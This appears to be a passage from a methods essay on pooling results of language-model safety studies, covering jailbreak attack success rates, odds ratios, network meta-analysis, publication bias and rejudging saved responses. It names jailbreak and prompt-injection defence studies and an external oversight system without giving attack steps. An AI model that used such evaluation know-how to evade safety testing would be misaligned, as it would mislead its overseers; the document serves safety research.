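Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no meta-analysis of safety interventions for language models. The closest thing is *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 88 studies of defences and reports their results without averaging them. One of its research questions was whether the results are comparable, and they mostly are not. The most common attack appears in only 25 of the 88 studies. Most report an attack success rate (ASR), but some report other measures of accuracy, and several leave it unclear whether people or a model judged the responses.

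Pooling may be difficult even for three of the studies that all used Llama 2 7B Chat, AdvBench prompts, the same attack and the ASR. Correia and colleagues found that these studies differed in prompt selection, model variant and settings such as temperature. The ASR of the undefended model also varied between them. Two other surveys, *SoK* (2025) and *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), also criticize the lack of a common definition of a successful attack.

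Odds ratios are hard to pool when a study records no harmful outputs in one or both conditions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an external oversight system around Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the system, the model refused every harmful request from three benchmarks. With the final version, the ASR was 2.7%. These rates apparently correspond to 0 and 6 harmful responses out of 225 in each condition, so calculating the odds ratio would require dividing by zero. A common fix adds 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 13, but adding 0.1 instead gives 63. The paper's item-level test found no significant difference between the two conditions. On a set of harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 0% in every condition. Such a result contributes nothing to a pooled odds ratio, and it will become more common as models improve. For rare events, Deeks and colleagues recommend methods such as Peto's,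 which needs no added constant.

Changing the effect measure doesn't always remove heterogeneity either. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* applied a mitigation to models answering two sets of medical prompts. Harmful outputs fell from 10.6% to 7.2% on written vignettes and from 46.6% to 24.5% on real-world data. These are reductions of 3.4 and 22.1 percentage points, or 32% and 47% in relative terms, with odds ratios of 0.65 and 0.37. The relative measures differ less between the two sets, as Deeks and colleagues would expect, but the mitigation still had a larger effect on the real-world data.

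Researchers have carried out meta-analyses on other effects of language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared how well models and humans persuade people, using 12 effects from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples, was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. I², the estimated share of variation between results that is not due to chance, was 76%, so models may well have been more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The search ended in May 2025 and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about current systems.

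In education, *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 188 effects from 133 studies. The overall effect on students was positive. It was strong for knowledge and skills, especially when a model tutored students over a longer period, but much less reliable for students' independence. Huang and colleagues warn against treating "LLM use" as a single treatment, and they estimated separate effects for three purposes of education. They also excluded studies whose control group used language models. A safety review would need a similar rule about what counts as no intervention.

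### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain why effects differ by relating them to features of the studies:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + u_i + e_i$$

Each x is a feature, such as the type of judge, and its β is the difference in effect associated with that feature. The term eᵢ is sampling error, and uᵢ is the real variation that the features don't explain.

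In medicine, even a large set of studies may not be enough to explain why their results differ. Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026), in *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, reanalysed 58 studies that compared the IQ of children born very early with that of children born at full term. When they accounted for the most important known features of the studies, τ² (the variance in true effects between studies) fell only from 0.11 to 0.08. When they used a language model to group the studies by similarity, τ² was 0.06 in one of the three groups but 0.11 and 0.15 in the others.

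A worse problem for safety interventions is that each kind is usually tested in its own way. Suppose study A tests a system prompt and judges outputs with a rubric, while study B tests preference tuning and judges outputs with a classifier. Their log odds ratios differ by 1 in favor of tuning. Tuning may be better by that amount, or the two may be equally good and the classifier may make any intervention look better than the rubric does. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more studies with the same pairings won't help. Separating them requires testing a prompt with the classifier or tuning with the rubric.

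The persuasion data show what happens when the features overlap in this way. All five effects for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single written messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Tested one at a time, neither the model, the format nor the topic was significantly related to persuasiveness. In a regression with all of them together, every feature was significant, and they explained 82% of the variance between studies. GPT-3 models now seemed more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is the reverse of the earlier comparison and not very plausible. That regression estimated six coefficients from 12 effects, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. (Their list of studies has seven effects from single messages and five from conversations, but the separate analysis of format counts eight and four. With so few effects, one such difference could matter.)

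### Comparing two interventions through a third

When no study has compared A with B, but some have compared A with C and others B with C, an analyst can subtract one result from the other:

$$d_{AB} = d_{AC} - d_{BC}, \qquad SE(d_{AB}) = \sqrt{SE(d_{AC})^2 + SE(d_{BC})^2}$$

Network meta-analysis extends indirect comparison to many interventions and combines the indirect estimates with direct ones where they exist. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) explains the method using the example of dietary advice. If some trials have compared doctors with dietitians and others have compared nurses with dietitians, doctors and nurses can be compared indirectly through their results against dietitians.

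If tuning has a log odds ratio of −1.5 against no intervention and a system prompt has one of −0.5, both with standard errors of 0.25, the indirect estimate for tuning against the prompt is −1.0, with a standard error of 0.35. This is an odds ratio of 0.37 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.74, so tuning seems clearly more effective than the prompt.

An indirect comparison of two interventions, through a comparator that both sets of studies share, is valid only under transitivity. This requires the two sets of studies to be alike, on average, in everything that changes the size of the effects. The shared comparator also has to be the same thing in both. For example, if the comparator is visits to a dietitian, and patients go every week in one set of trials but every month in the other, the indirect comparison is not valid. A practical check is whether a single trial could sensibly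 assign its participants to any of the interventions.

Tuning, filtering and prompting fail this check if the comparator is "no intervention":

| Intervention | What "no intervention" usually means |
|---|---|
| Preference tuning | A pretrained or supervised fine-tuned model |
| Data filtering | A model pretrained on unfiltered text, sometimes without any chat training |
| System prompt | A finished chat model, already tuned for safety, with the prompt removed |

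Studies of system prompts usually use a baseline model that has already been tuned, and tuning is the intervention that tuning studies test. A trial that randomly assigned whole training projects to a filter, tuning or a prompt would test the prompt on untuned models. These models follow instructions poorly, and studies of system prompts rarely use them.

The starting model can matter a great deal. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports the ASR of three models with and without a safety prompt:

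| Model | No prompt | Safety prompt | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.18 |

The three models start from almost the same attack success rate, so a floor effect can't explain the differences. If another intervention had an odds ratio of 0.3 on Mistral, an indirect comparison with the prompt's result on Llama would favour the prompt, even though the other intervention would do better in a direct test on Mistral.

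*SEDATE* (2026), which adjusts a set of neurons inside the model, gives weaker evidence on the same point. The method reduced unsafe outputs by more than 50 percentage points in several models without safety training. Among instruction-tuned models, the reduction was 40 points for Mistral in English and at most 15 for Llama in Japanese. Some of this gap is probably a floor effect, because tuned models tend to have fewer unsafe outputs to remove.

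An analyst can partly fix the network by listing each baseline separately, for example as "Llama 3 8B Instruct with no system prompt". If studies of prompts and studies of output classifiers both used that baseline, it would be reasonable to compare the two interventions indirectly, provided the test prompts and judges also matched. Filters would probably be in a separate network with no link to the prompts. An analyst can detect a failure of transitivity only where someone has also compared the interventions directly, by checking whether the direct and indirect estimates disagree.

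Analysts should never drop each study's comparator and compare the tuned models from some studies directly with the prompted models from others. Chaimani and colleagues reject the equivalent comparison in medicine because it loses the benefit of randomisation within each trial. A league table of attack success rates copied from different papers has the same flaw.

### Results that never appear

A meta-analysis will make interventions look too effective if teams publish favourable results and leave the rest unpublished. If many teams test an intervention that has no effect, each with a standard error of 0.25 on the log odds ratio, and only the significantly favourable results are published, the published odds ratios will average about 0.56. I² will be 0%, because results that all come from the same thin tail of the distribution agree closely. Low heterogeneity therefore doesn't prove that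 a literature is sound.

Two common checks for publication bias look for a link between a study's size and its result. Egger's test checks whether small studies show systematically different effects from large ones, as they would if small studies needed a striking result to be published. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel plot and adds them back. Hölbling and colleagues used both. Egger's test indicated possible bias (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill found no missing studies. They conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, which seems a little generous given the conflicting results. Both checks need at least ten or so effects to be much use. In safety research, small studies could also differ for reasons other than publication bias, for example if teams use fewer prompts on models that are expensive to run.

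Many defences have also been tested only by their inventors. The review by Correia and colleagues included a study only if it proposed, built and benchmarked a defence, so nearly all the results in its catalogue come from inventors. Inventors choose the attacks and the rival methods, and they have more reason to improve their own method than its competitors. In *Patching LLM Like Software*, the proposed patch lowers the ASR to 0.0% on all three models, while the rival safety prompt leaves it at 28% to 57%. The patch may be that good, but a better prompt or an attack designed against the patch could narrow the gap. Once there are enough independent tests, a reviewer can analyse them separately from the inventors' tests.

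Registering test plans in advance would make unpublished failures visible, as it has to some extent in medicine. More papers like *Enmo Safety*, which reports that its system fixed three items and broke two, would also help.

### Judging the saved responses again

Most of these problems come from averaging summary figures. Researchers who can get the models' responses can do better by pooling the responses and judging them all in the same way. Medical researchers sometimes do this with patient records, which they collect from every trial and analyse together. Language model responses are even better suited to this method, because a new judge can read exactly the same text years later.

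The analyst would start with the requests that all the studies have in common and run one judge over all the responses to them, without telling it which system wrote which. People would label a sample from each system to measure the judge's errors. Next comes the number of attempts. If a study saved n responses to a request and c of them were harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K attempts is estimated by

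$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

If 3 of 50 responses to a request are harmful, the estimated chance of getting at least one harmful response in ten attempts is about 50%. An analyst can therefore compare a study that made 50 attempts per request with one that made ten, using ten attempts for both, provided both saved every response. The analyst can't do this if a team kept only the worst response to each request or stopped at the first success.

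Once the judge and the number of attempts are the same across studies, the analyst calculates each study's reduction against its own baseline and checks how much heterogeneity remains. It may come from differences in the models, their training, the attacks or the meaning of "no intervention". Attack prompts written for one particular model are especially hard to match across studies.

Some suitable data exist. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes 11,100 responses with labels that people checked in two rounds. The responses cover 100 harmful goals, 12 kinds of attack and 11 target models or configurations. Every combination would make 13,200 responses, so about one in six is missing, and an analyst would need to know why before comparing targets. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) provides code, thresholds and scripts that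 rebuild every table from stored verdicts. An analyst can recalculate a rate or an interval from those verdicts, but would need the text of the responses to use a new judge.

For a full reanalysis, a study would have to release:

- every response, including refusals, blocked outputs and failed attempts, from both the baseline and the changed system
- each prompt exactly as sent, with an identifier for the underlying request so that analysts can match rewordings
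- the exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and active safeguards
- an identifier for each training run
- the order of the attempts and the rule for stopping
- the original verdicts, the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and any human labels
- the harmless test prompts and the responses to them, so that over-refusal can be compared too.

Asking for data after publication is a poor substitute for reporting it in the paper. Hölbling and colleagues requested missing statistics for four studies and had to exclude all four because they didn't receive enough information. A request also can't supply runs that were never done. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports only one run of the full experiment and, partly for that reason, claims no statistical significance. A meta-analyst who calculated a standard error from its prompts alone would give the study too much weight.

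New studies can avoid most of these problems by using one protocol from the start. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) combines 29 defences and 19 ways of judging responses in one framework, so researchers can run them under the same conditions. This takes more computing than rejudging old responses, but it also makes the models and baselines match.

Releasing everything could cause harm, because the most important responses may contain working instructions for serious crimes, and conversations with real users are private. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, and often let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system without taking copies away. A developer could do the same, or run an outside team's judge on its own computers and share only the verdicts. If it shared only the verdicts, people outside the company would still need to check a sample of the responses to measure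 how often the judge was wrong.
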